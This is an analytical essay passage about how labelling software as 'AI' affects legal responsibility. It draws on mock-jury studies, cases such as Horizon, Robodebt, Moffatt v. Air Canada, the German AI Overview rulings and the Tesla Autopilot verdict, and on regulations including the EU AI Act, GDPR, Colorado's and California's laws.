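These experiments randomly assigned people to read stories that differed in a few known ways, which never happens in real trials. They are good evidence that disagreeing with an AI can hurt a radiologist's case, or that taking a second look at the scan can help it, but poor evidence of how many real juries would find against the radiologist.

The participants decided alone, in minutes, from a short text. A real jury hears witnesses and rival experts, gets instructions from a judge and must reach a verdict together. If 36% of people are inclined to blame an AI system, a jury of twelve would include about four of them on average, and no one knows whether they would persuade the others or give way. Deliberation might reduce leakage if a juror asks why the victim should pay for the machine's mistake, or increase it if the company's lawyer has spent the trial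 criticising the victim.

The samples also differ from juries. Nguyen and colleagues recruited only graduates, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded almost half of their American participants. Jurors confused by the instructions stay on the jury, and their confusion may affect the verdict.

Nguyen and colleagues cite one study of real verdicts, by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to assign victims more than half of the fault in states where doing so bars victims from recovering damages. This is a correlation, and the states may differ in other ways. But it suggests that real jurors, who have seen the victim in court, may adjust the fault they assign to fit the rule more readily than people reading about "Mr. V" online.

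Tobia and colleagues note that most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Lawyers settle them partly by guessing what a jury would do, so jurors' reactions to AI can influence payments even without a trial.

None of these experiments replaced "AI" with "software". The radiology study compared an AI with no machine at all, RAND compared an algorithm with people, and every mock juror in the fault-sharing experiment read about generative AI. The results show what can happen to a machine's share of the fault, but not whether the label makes that share larger. Researchers could easily test this with the data-loss story by telling half of the participants that an "AI system" had deleted the shop's records and the other half that a "software tool" had. If fewer people assigned any fault to the software tool, there would be less to redistribute when jurors cannot blame the machine. But they might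 instead have assigned its share to the shop owner from the start, leaving him no better off.

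## Has calling a system AI made a difference in court?

No mock-jury study has compared an "AI system" with a "software tool", but real courts have heard cases about both, and defendants have argued differently in them. In the best-known disputes over ordinary software, the organisation insisted that the software was right, so the person it accused must be at fault. Companies with AI products have more often argued that the AI was separate from them, or that users know AI makes mistakes.

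### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Self-employed subpostmasters run most British Post Office branches, and their contracts made them liable for losses they caused by carelessness. From 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a program supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon.

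English law made it hard to blame the software. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) gives the history. Under an act of 1984, prosecutors could rely on a computer's output only if they showed that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the output. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended dropping this requirement, and Parliament dropped it. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it worked.

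A subpostmaster would have struggled to produce that evidence, because she could see her own screen and receipts, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known bugs. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, told a jury in 2010 that Horizon was at fault for the money missing from her accounts. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

The presumption was only part of the cause of the convictions. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting, so no jury weighed the evidence against them. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, it relied mainly on the Post Office's failure to investigate Horizon and to disclose what it knew. The judges said that by insisting on Horizon's reliability the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof". It might have done the same under the 1984 act,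 by certifying that the computer worked.

Blame eventually moved from the subpostmasters to the Post Office. In 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls and that its first version "was not remotely robust". Parliament quashed the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024. In July 2025 the public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams found that some senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors. Horizon was plainly not an AI, and none of these bodies had to decide whether it was.

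The presumption remained in place after the convictions were overturned. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on whether it was still fit for purpose, and the consultation closed that April. The presumption was still in force later that year, when Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called for urgent reform.

The ministry wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, and lists Horizon, fraud detectors and plagiarism detectors as examples. It would exclude evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs, and also breathalyser readouts. Excluding breathalysers is odd, because they calculate an alcohol level from a measurement, and a fault in that calculation could lead to a sober driver being convicted.

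Probable Futures, an academic project, proposed three levels of scrutiny, one for complex probabilistic systems, one for semi-automated technologies, and one for regulated, rule-based devices. It also proposed moving the burden of proof to the prosecution. Sorting by technique makes some sense, since a court can test a fixed rule more easily than a learned one. But Horizon was an accounting program when it did its damage, and treating such a program as low-risk because it was not AI would repeat the mistake made with Horizon. To address this, the project says scrutiny should also depend on transparency, on which Horizon would have done badly, and on regulatory oversight.

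### Robodebt

Robodebt was technically simpler than Horizon. The Australian government used it from 2015 to 2019 to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The software compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person could not explain the difference, it divided the annual income by 26 and used the result as their income for every fortnight.

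Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Her income averaged over the year is A$500 a fortnight, so the software would calculate that she had A$6,500 in unreported income over the 13 fortnights on benefits and owed some of the benefits back. To clear herself, she might need payslips from years earlier.

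As with Horizon, the accused had to disprove a machine's figure. In 2021 Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had accepted in an earlier case that averaging alone could not prove a debt.

A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. Holmes called the scheme "crude and cruel" and held ministers and senior officials responsible. She found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison rejected this finding. Holmes also concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent. In a sealed chapter,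 she referred several people to other authorities for possible action.

The people in charge of Robodebt were still blamed, although the nickname, which critics gave the scheme, suggests a robot acting by itself. Holmes could trace their decisions through documents, including legal advice from 2014 that income averaging did not fit the law. In the path model of blame, this evidence moves the case from careless error towards knowing wrongdoing. If a neural network had replaced the division by 26, the calculation would have been harder to inspect, but the legal advice would have been just as easy to read.

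### A chatbot that answers for itself

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could book at full price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the real rule, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

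Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$812, including interest and fees.

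Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers described it only as an automated system that responds to a user's prompts. He could decide the case without knowing whether the system followed a script or had learned from data, though later accounts often present the decision as a ruling about AI. An ordinary web page with the wrong deadline would presumably have cost the airline the same amount.

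The case is weak evidence of how courts in general would treat the airline's argument. Small-claims decisions don't bind other tribunals, the sum was small, and the phrase "separate legal entity" comes from Rivers's summary of the defence. But the case does show that if the chatbot had been responsible for its own mistake, Moffatt would have had a claim against something that owned nothing.

### Search results in Google's own words

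Google puts a summary written by generative AI above some of its search results. In January 2026 someone searched for the name of a Munich publishing business together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The summary began with "yes" and said the publisher engaged in dubious practices, such as trapping customers in subscriptions. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies, and the first source it cited did not mention the publisher.

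On 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court ordered Google not to repeat most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 each time it did (LG München I, 2026). German courts had long held search engines liable for linked pages only after someone reported an obvious violation. The Munich judges held that the summary was Google's own statement because it answered the question in its own words and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

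When the judges compared the summary with other automated functions, what it did mattered more than whether it was AI. Links are automated too, but they point to what other people have written. The Federal Court of Justice had already held Google responsible in principle for autocomplete suggestions, though normally only after a complaint. The summary went further because it gave an answer instead of suggesting a question. Google also had a practical way to check the summary, by comparing it with the pages it drew on.

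Google argued in its defence that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that whoever makes a statement is not normally excused because readers could disprove it by further research, and that nothing in the summary warned readers that it might be unreliable. The summary was headed "Übersicht mit KI" ("overview with AI"), so the judges evidently did not regard the word "AI" as a warning.

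The court did treat the text differently in one respect because a machine had written it. German law strongly protects opinions, even unfounded ones. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because the opinion came mainly from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. This probably did not change the outcome, since the opinion rested on a connection to other companies that did not exist. In a closer case, a company might find a machine's opinion harder to defend than an employee's.

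The Munich case is weak evidence about moral blame because the rule the judges applied does not require fault, the order was provisional, and it awarded the publishers no damages. In June, So reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling on allegations of false* (2026) that Google was about to appeal.

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court reached a different result on the same product. A perfume company objected to AI Overviews that named its brands and directed users to cheaper imitations. The company argued in LG Berlin II (2026), much as the publishers had, that Google controlled the algorithms and created new content. The court found that Google had not used the trademarks in its own advertising. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that the summaries largely matched the search results below them and included a link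 for each statement, and that Google sells no perfume. The cases involved different areas of law, but the function had the same name in both, so the name can't explain why Google lost one and won the other.

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) cites rulings from Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and sees German courts converging on the view that companies are responsible for what their generative systems produce. The Berlin decision makes that look less settled, and the Federal Court of Justice has not yet decided the appeal in the Hamm case.

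A user who provokes a harmful output may bear more of the responsibility for it. In a copyright case summarised by Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's online legal database, the Munich court held the operators of a language model liable for what it produced in response to simple prompts, but accepted that control could pass to a user who provoked the output. Carro and Lagnado's participants made a similar distinction, blaming a user much more for ordering a crime than for asking for money.

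Warnings about AI helped the company in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), in which an American radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had received warnings about the chatbot's limits and had quickly established that the claim was false. The summary in the Munich case was public and carried no such warning. The word "AI" may therefore help a company when it comes with specific warnings that the reader has understood.

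### Autopilot

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was using "Autopilot", Tesla's driver-assistance system, on a road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car ran through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the parked car, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

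In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), Tesla had to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The jury could assign a share of the responsibility to McGee even though he had already settled and was not a defendant, but it could not assign one to the Autopilot software.

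The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla's choice of the name "Autopilot" showed it was willing to mislead people, Fortune (2025) reports. They also had arguments that did not depend on the name. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment Opinion* describes two of them, that drivers could switch Autopilot on where it was not designed to work and that the system did too little to keep them attentive. McGee's car had locked him out of Autopilot for inattention 23 times in three months, but he could restore it by parking and setting off again.

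Jurors also heard about Tesla's crash record and suggestions that it had deleted data, and the verdict doesn't show how much each of these counted. An earlier jury had cleared Tesla in a case involving a product with the same name, but there the driver had been drinking. Marquette Law School points out that if McGee had sued, his 67% share of the blame would have left him with nothing in most states.

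A product's name can matter in law as well as in jurors' minds. Under one test in Florida, a product is defective if it fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. A name such as "Autopilot" can raise that expectation, and the survey of drivers described earlier suggests that it does. Business groups supporting Tesla reply in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that drivers knew they had to stay alert, that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that McGee was overriding the system by pressing the accelerator.

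Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed, and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have backed the appeal. They want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

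California's case against Tesla concerned only the terms it used in marketing, and nobody had to show that they had caused a crash. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading because cars with these features could not drive themselves. The administrative judge said the naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). The department gave Tesla 60 days to act or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and kept its licence, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*. It has also sued to overturn the finding, according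 to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

This is the clearest example of a name itself having legal consequences, but it involves a name that exaggerates what a product can do, and "AI" is usually vague rather than false. If a vendor told the tenant's city that a simple income calculator "understands each applicant's circumstances", that claim could become evidence against the vendor, but calling the calculator "AI" would be harder to challenge.

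### Does negligence law need foreseeable errors?

Legal scholars disagree about whether AI changes responsibility or only seems to. Andrew Selbst argues in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that it does. Negligence requires foreseeable harm, and a doctor or driver who uses AI may know that it sometimes errs but be unable to tell when, because it relies on statistical patterns that may not make sense to a human. She cannot guard against an error she can't recognise. If she took reasonable care, she isn't negligent, and the injured person may go uncompensated. Selbst adds that people are bad at monitoring machines, that AI brings new security weaknesses, and that its errors may fall unevenly on different groups.

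Courts usually ask only whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact error. A city that buys a system with a known rate of wrong refusals can foresee that some eligible tenants will lose their benefits, and can set up an appeals process. This point is stronger against the city than against the supervisor, who sees one case at a time. Selbst's argument is about users, so it still applies to her.

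The Horizon case suggests that the problem predates AI. Subpostmasters could not predict or recognise bugs in an accounting program, just as doctors cannot predict a neural network's mistakes. Once Fujitsu's records came out, however, experts could identify particular bugs, which may be impossible with a learned model. The Munich judges did not need to look inside Google's model, because they could compare its summary with the sources and find that the sources did not contain one of its claims. Selbst's problem is therefore most serious where nothing outside the system shows the right answer, as with a prediction of reoffending.

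In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Ryan Abbott suggests another way to protect victims. When a computer takes over a person's job, he would compare what it did with what a reasonable person would have done, and make its supplier pay if it fell short. The supplier would be liable even if nobody could have foreseen or explained the error.

### Machines as substitute people

Abbott's test treats the computer as if it had taken a person's place. Jack Balkin has warned about the risks of thinking this way. In *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), he describes a "substitution effect", in which people treat robots as stand-ins for humans or animals for some purposes and as tools for others. In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017), he criticises the belief that a program contains a little person with good or bad intentions, and argues that the law should look at the people and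 companies who use algorithms to exercise power over others.

Air Canada's defence is close to what Balkin had in mind. Treating a machine like a person does harm when the comparison leaves out the employer. But it can increase accountability if the machine is compared to an employee, since employers usually answer for their employees' mistakes. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White propose treating some systems as legal agents of the people or companies they act for. On that view, the city would answer for its software as it would for a clerk.

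Ryan Calo's *Robots in American Law* (2016) examines how judges make such comparisons, using nine case studies from half a century of decisions. In one, a Maryland court had to decide whether a restaurant's mechanical puppets "performed", since the state taxed food sold where there was a performance. It decided they did not, because a machine that repeats a programmed routine lacks the spontaneity of a human performer. Calo also found judges using "robot" as a metaphor for people without a will of their own, which can excuse someone who acted under another's control. The supervisor's lawyer could try a similar argument, that the supervisor had become a robot for the city's computer.

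The German cases fit Calo's account up to a point. Google lost in Munich, where the judges saw its summary as a statement by an author, and won in Berlin, where the judges saw a search tool. But both courts gave reasons for choosing their comparison, such as whether the text went beyond its sources. Calo's case studies also can't show whether the metaphor or the decision came first. Judges write their opinions after reaching a decision, so a metaphor may justify the result without having caused it, much as Alicke doubts the reasons people give for ordinary blame.

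In a 2015 essay, Balkin responded to Calo's argument that robots have essential qualities that will challenge the law, including acting in the physical world and doing things nobody expected. Balkin doubts that technologies have essential qualities and thinks legal problems depend on how people use them. The cases here slightly support Balkin's view, because a fixed formula in a benefits office caused more legal trouble than a chatbot that made up a refund policy. But they include no robot and only one accident, the crash in Key Largo.

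### Would legal personhood shield the people behind a machine?

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would be liable for the damage they cause. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant opposed this in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accept that lawmakers could do it, since companies are already legal persons. But they object that owners could let a robot take on risks and leave its victims with a claim only against the robot, which would have no money and no fear of punishment.

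They support this with the example of the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that tried to stabilise the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing large debts. Because it was a separate legal person, English courts would not make its member governments pay its creditors.

Supporters of personhood reply that the law could require every electronic person to have insurance or its own funds, as some countries require new companies to have a minimum amount of capital. Courts can also occasionally make a company's owners pay if they have abused its separate status. These measures would reduce the danger, but lawmakers could instead require a robot's owner to buy the insurance, without making the robot a person. In the mock-jury study by Nguyen and colleagues, a 30% share assigned to an AI would have cost the victim $30,000 unless the AI could pay. Personhood would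 put that share on the verdict form, and the insurance would have to cover it.

### What a handful of cases can show

The table sets out the main disputes.

| Dispute | System | Main defence or accusation | Who had to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Accounting program | The program was right, so the subpostmaster took the money | Subpostmasters at first, then the Post Office |
| Robodebt | Averaging formula | The recipient had to disprove the debt | Benefit recipients at first, then ministers and officials |
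| Moffatt | Chatbot, technique unknown | The airline was not liable for what the chatbot said | The airline |
| Munich | Generative AI | Users know that AI can be wrong | Google, subject to appeal |
| Miami | Driver assistance called "Autopilot" | The driver alone was at fault | The driver and Tesla, subject to appeal |

People accused on the basis of ordinary software waited far longer for a remedy than people harmed by the chatbot or the AI summary. It took about two decades for the first Horizon convictions to be quashed, while Moffatt won in about 15 months and the Munich publishers in about four. But the subpostmasters faced a criminal accusation in which the other side held the evidence, whereas Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The cases also differ in the kind of claim, period, country and sum at stake. Any of these differences could explain the gap, even if judges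 trust "AI" as much as "computers".

The cases are also a biased sample. Tesla settled an earlier case over a fatal crash just before trial, and the Miami case would have ended without a verdict if Tesla had accepted an offer to settle for $60 million. Disputes become famous when an organisation makes a bold argument and loses, and nobody has counted the customers who believed a chatbot and gave up.

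Moffatt and Munich are enough to disprove a general rule that a company escapes liability when an automated system produced the words. Horizon shows that responsibility can stay hidden for years even when a program follows hand-written rules. These cases do not show how often either outcome occurs, or whether the subpostmasters would have done better if the Post Office had called Horizon an AI.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing disputes over the same kind of decision in the same court, such as appeals against refused benefits, and recording what each party called the software. They would have to allow for parties choosing their words strategically. Cigna denied that its claims software was AI or even an algorithm, while Google relied on the public's knowledge that AI makes mistakes. A city defending its refusal of the tenant could call its system a simple calculator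 when she asks how it works, and an unpredictable AI when she asks why nobody stopped it.

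## Can accountability rules be written so that the label does not matter?

A city benefits from switching between the labels "calculator" and "AI" only if the law treats the two differently. In the European Union it does, because the AI Act applies only to AI. Data protection law and several newer rules apply to certain decisions, whatever software makes them, and product liability law applies to certain kinds of harm. Each approach still leaves some room to gain an advantage by choosing a description carefully.

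### Rules for "AI"

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that decide who qualifies for essential public benefits such as help with housing. The vendor of such a system must manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. A city that uses one must appoint competent overseers and assess how the system could affect people's rights, and a tenant who is refused help can ask for an explanation. The law firm Stevens & Bolton explains in *Defining AI* (2025) that a system outside the Act's definition of AI is not directly subject to the Act.

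The European Commission published its guidelines on that definition in February 2025 and formally adopted them in July. They are not binding, and they place four kinds of software outside the definition:

- software that improves or speeds up established mathematical methods
- basic data processing, which follows fixed rules that people programmed, such as filtering a customer list
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that evaluates positions with a preset formula instead of learning from games
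- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average

Software that only compares a tenant's income with a limit is basic data processing, and the averaging formula behind Robodebt almost certainly is too. A European government could run the same scheme without having any duties under the AI Act, though other laws would still apply.

It is also hard to tell which systems count as AI. The guidelines include expert systems because these reason from knowledge that people have encoded. If a vendor put the city's housing rules into an expert system, the result would probably be AI, but the same rules written as a long list of if-then instructions probably wouldn't be, even though both versions would refuse the same tenants. The Commission's examples of AI include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, but a later paragraph mentions "certain non-AI medical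 device expert systems" without explaining the difference. According to Data Protection Report, the guidelines magnified a contradiction already present in the Act's preamble over whether systems based on rules written solely by people can count as AI.

Lawyers also disagree about regression, the method behind many credit scores. Hogan Lovells' *What is an AI system?* lists linear regression among the excluded tools. Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* says the exclusion covers only systems that speed up or improve methods such as regression. The narrower reading fits the Act better, because the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use and a blanket exclusion for regression would exempt many of the scores lenders use.

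Under the guidelines, many years of use is one sign that a system does only basic data processing. This favours old software, but Horizon was still producing false shortfalls after years of use.

A vendor can't avoid the Act by renaming a neural network, because the guidelines classify a system by its architecture and functions. But the vendor classifies its own product first, and a city that buys an "eligibility calculator" may never ask how it works. The vendor then saves the cost of compliance until a regulator or claimant examines the system. A vendor could also legitimately leave the Act's scope by replacing a learned model with cruder hand-written rules, even if the new version refused more eligible tenants.

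Even vendors that accept the label have some time left. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Duties for listed uses, such as benefit decisions, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers identical copies sold later, so if a vendor sold its first copy in early 2027, a city that bought one in 2029 would have until August 2030.

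### Regulating verbs instead of nouns

The law professors Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley foresaw this problem in *You Might Be a Robot* (2020), arguing that there may be no right legal definition of robots or AI. The technology changes quickly, experts disagree about what it includes, and the lines between people, robots and ordinary machines keep blurring. A definition written for one target therefore tends to miss it or catch other things. Their examples include a Californian law on social media bots, which defined "bot" so broadly that a person posting from a smartphone might count as one. They also cite American vehicle safety standards, which were written as if every driver were human and so could have kept better machine drivers off the road.

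Casey and Lemley recommend regulating behaviour ("verbs, not nouns"). Where the law must decide whether something is a robot, they would have courts do so case by case, guided by a list of functional criteria.

Their advice about verbs is easier to accept than their advice about courts, because judging case by case suits lawsuits after a harm better than it suits duties that organisations must fulfil in advance. The Commission's guidelines already require each system to be judged individually, and lawyers complain that they can't tell what is covered. A judge can examine one system after a dispute arises, but a city has to know before it buys a system whether it must appoint overseers and assess the risks.

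### Rules for decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already bases its rules on what is done with people's data, whatever the technology. Its preamble states that protection "should not depend on the techniques used", so that nobody can avoid the law by changing techniques. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with protections for the people affected.

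Under Article 22, the city would gain nothing by describing its software as a simple program. It would instead argue that the supervisor made the decision, because the article does not apply if a human really did. European regulators disregard token human involvement, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's score could itself count as the decision if a lender drew strongly on it. The supervisor's involvement looks token, since she had forty seconds and saw one word. Even so, the rule gives organisations a reason to put a human at the end of the process, where she may become a moral crumple zone.

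Canada's federal rules avoid this problem by also covering decisions that software only supports. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", and its list of techniques ranges from rules-based systems to neural networks. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the directive still applies when an official makes the final decision, and gives the example of a system that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or refusal.

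The directive makes a senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for meeting its requirements. It also requires departments that buy proprietary software to keep the right to access and test it for audits and court proceedings. The subpostmasters accused because of Horizon had no comparable access to Fujitsu's records.

The directive binds about 97 federal institutions and no cities, the Canada Revenue Agency is exempt, and the penalties for breaking it are internal to the government. The guide also excludes systems that only carry out calculations or apply clear criteria from legislation, such as a minimum age of 18. Applying an age limit requires no judgement, so the exclusion makes sense when the program is right. But a program can apply a clear rule wrongly, and a department could avoid the duty to test its system by describing it as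 a mere calculation.

Colorado has tried both approaches. Its earlier law regulated "high-risk" AI systems, but a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

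The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or recommendation, that people use to make or assist a decision about an individual. Its main duties apply when the output materially influences a decision in certain areas, including jobs, loans, housing and public benefits. Within 30 days of a refusal, the deployer must explain in plain language what the decision was and what part the technology played. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the decision, consider the primary evidence and not simply default to the system's output. The supervisor's forty-second review would not meet these requirements, although the deployer only has to offer a human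 review as far as is "commercially reasonable".

The law also has courts divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame, but only in lawsuits over unlawful discrimination. A developer is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. The law voids contract terms that would protect either company from paying for its own part in the discrimination. It also rules out using the technology as an excuse for breaking any other legal duty.

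Changing what the law covers did not make it stricter. The earlier law required reasonable care from developers and deployers, as well as annual impact assessments, and the new one drops both requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the duties to explain and review, usually after giving the organisation 60 days to correct a violation, so a tenant who never received an explanation could not sue for one under this law.

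Colorado's drafters also found it hard to avoid naming technologies. Nearly any software can assist a decision, so they excluded fourteen kinds of technology by name, including calculators, databases and spell-checkers. Spreadsheets are exempt if they need human analysis and do not use machine learning, so the definition again depends partly on technique. The law does not define "calculator", so a vendor might now prefer to call its product one.

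The law also excludes activities relating to fraud prevention, but its wording leaves unclear how far this exclusion extends. An agency that rejected claims as suspected fraud, as Michigan did with MiDAS, could try to argue that its system was exempt. So under a law about decisions, an agency gains less from calling its system "AI" or "software", but it can gain more from describing the system's purpose in a way that fits an exemption.

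### Liability for harm

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for certain harms from defective products without proof of fault, and it defines products to include software, whatever technique the software uses or decision it makes. A vendor gains nothing by arguing that its program isn't AI, because an accounting program and a neural network are both software. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software counted as a product.

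The directive treats the difference between them mainly as a question of proof. A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, but complicated old code could qualify too.

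The main weakness for the tenant is that the harms that count include death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. She therefore could not claim for the missing benefit. If the arrears had made her clinically depressed, she might have a claim against the vendor, but she would have to persuade a court that people are entitled to expect benefits software not to cause such harm. She could not claim against the city unless it had developed the software itself.

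In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who claim under national law that someone, such as an organisation using an AI system, was at fault. The Product Liability Directive does not cover such claims. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The proposal would have helped the tenant prove her case if the city's system was AI, but not if it was hand-written software.

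### Barring the excuse that AI acted by itself

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which reproduces the enacted text. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell wrote the bill, AB 316, to ensure that someone remains answerable when AI causes harm, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

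The ban was a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had used the argument successfully, and its only example of an attempt was Air Canada's defence in the chatbot case.

The bill's opponents, the business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that judges would read it as banning all evidence about an AI system. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available (California Legislature, 2025). Under the enacted text, defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other person or entity. The injured person still has to prove every part of her case.

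In terms of the path model, the law stops the city from arguing that the AI was the responsible agent and refused the tenant by itself, but lets the city deny that it had the capacity to prevent the harm. The city could argue that nobody could have foreseen the error, which is close to Matthias's reasoning about learning machines. It could also blame the vendor, and the law does nothing to stop it from shifting fault to the tenant by pointing to an ambiguous answer on the tenant's form.

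AB 316 defines AI much as the EU does, so it doesn't cover rule-based software. This gap probably matters little, since few judges would accept that a list of if-then rules had acted autonomously. Colorado's broader wording avoids the gap by barring automated technology as an excuse, whatever the technique.

### The case for rules about AI

Supporters of AI-specific rules argue that AI creates problems that older software does not. The California committee quotes the American standards agency NIST, which considers the risks of AI "in many ways unique". The data behind a system can change in ways that alter its behaviour, and its failures are hard to detect and respond to. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attacks and lack of transparency as risks inherent in AI systems.

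Opacity is the strongest of these reasons. If the law required the tenant to identify the mistake, she could point to a faulty line of code in a conventional program, but she might find nothing to point to in a neural network. She would then lose because of how the system was built. Lawmakers can reasonably ease the burden of proof in such a case.

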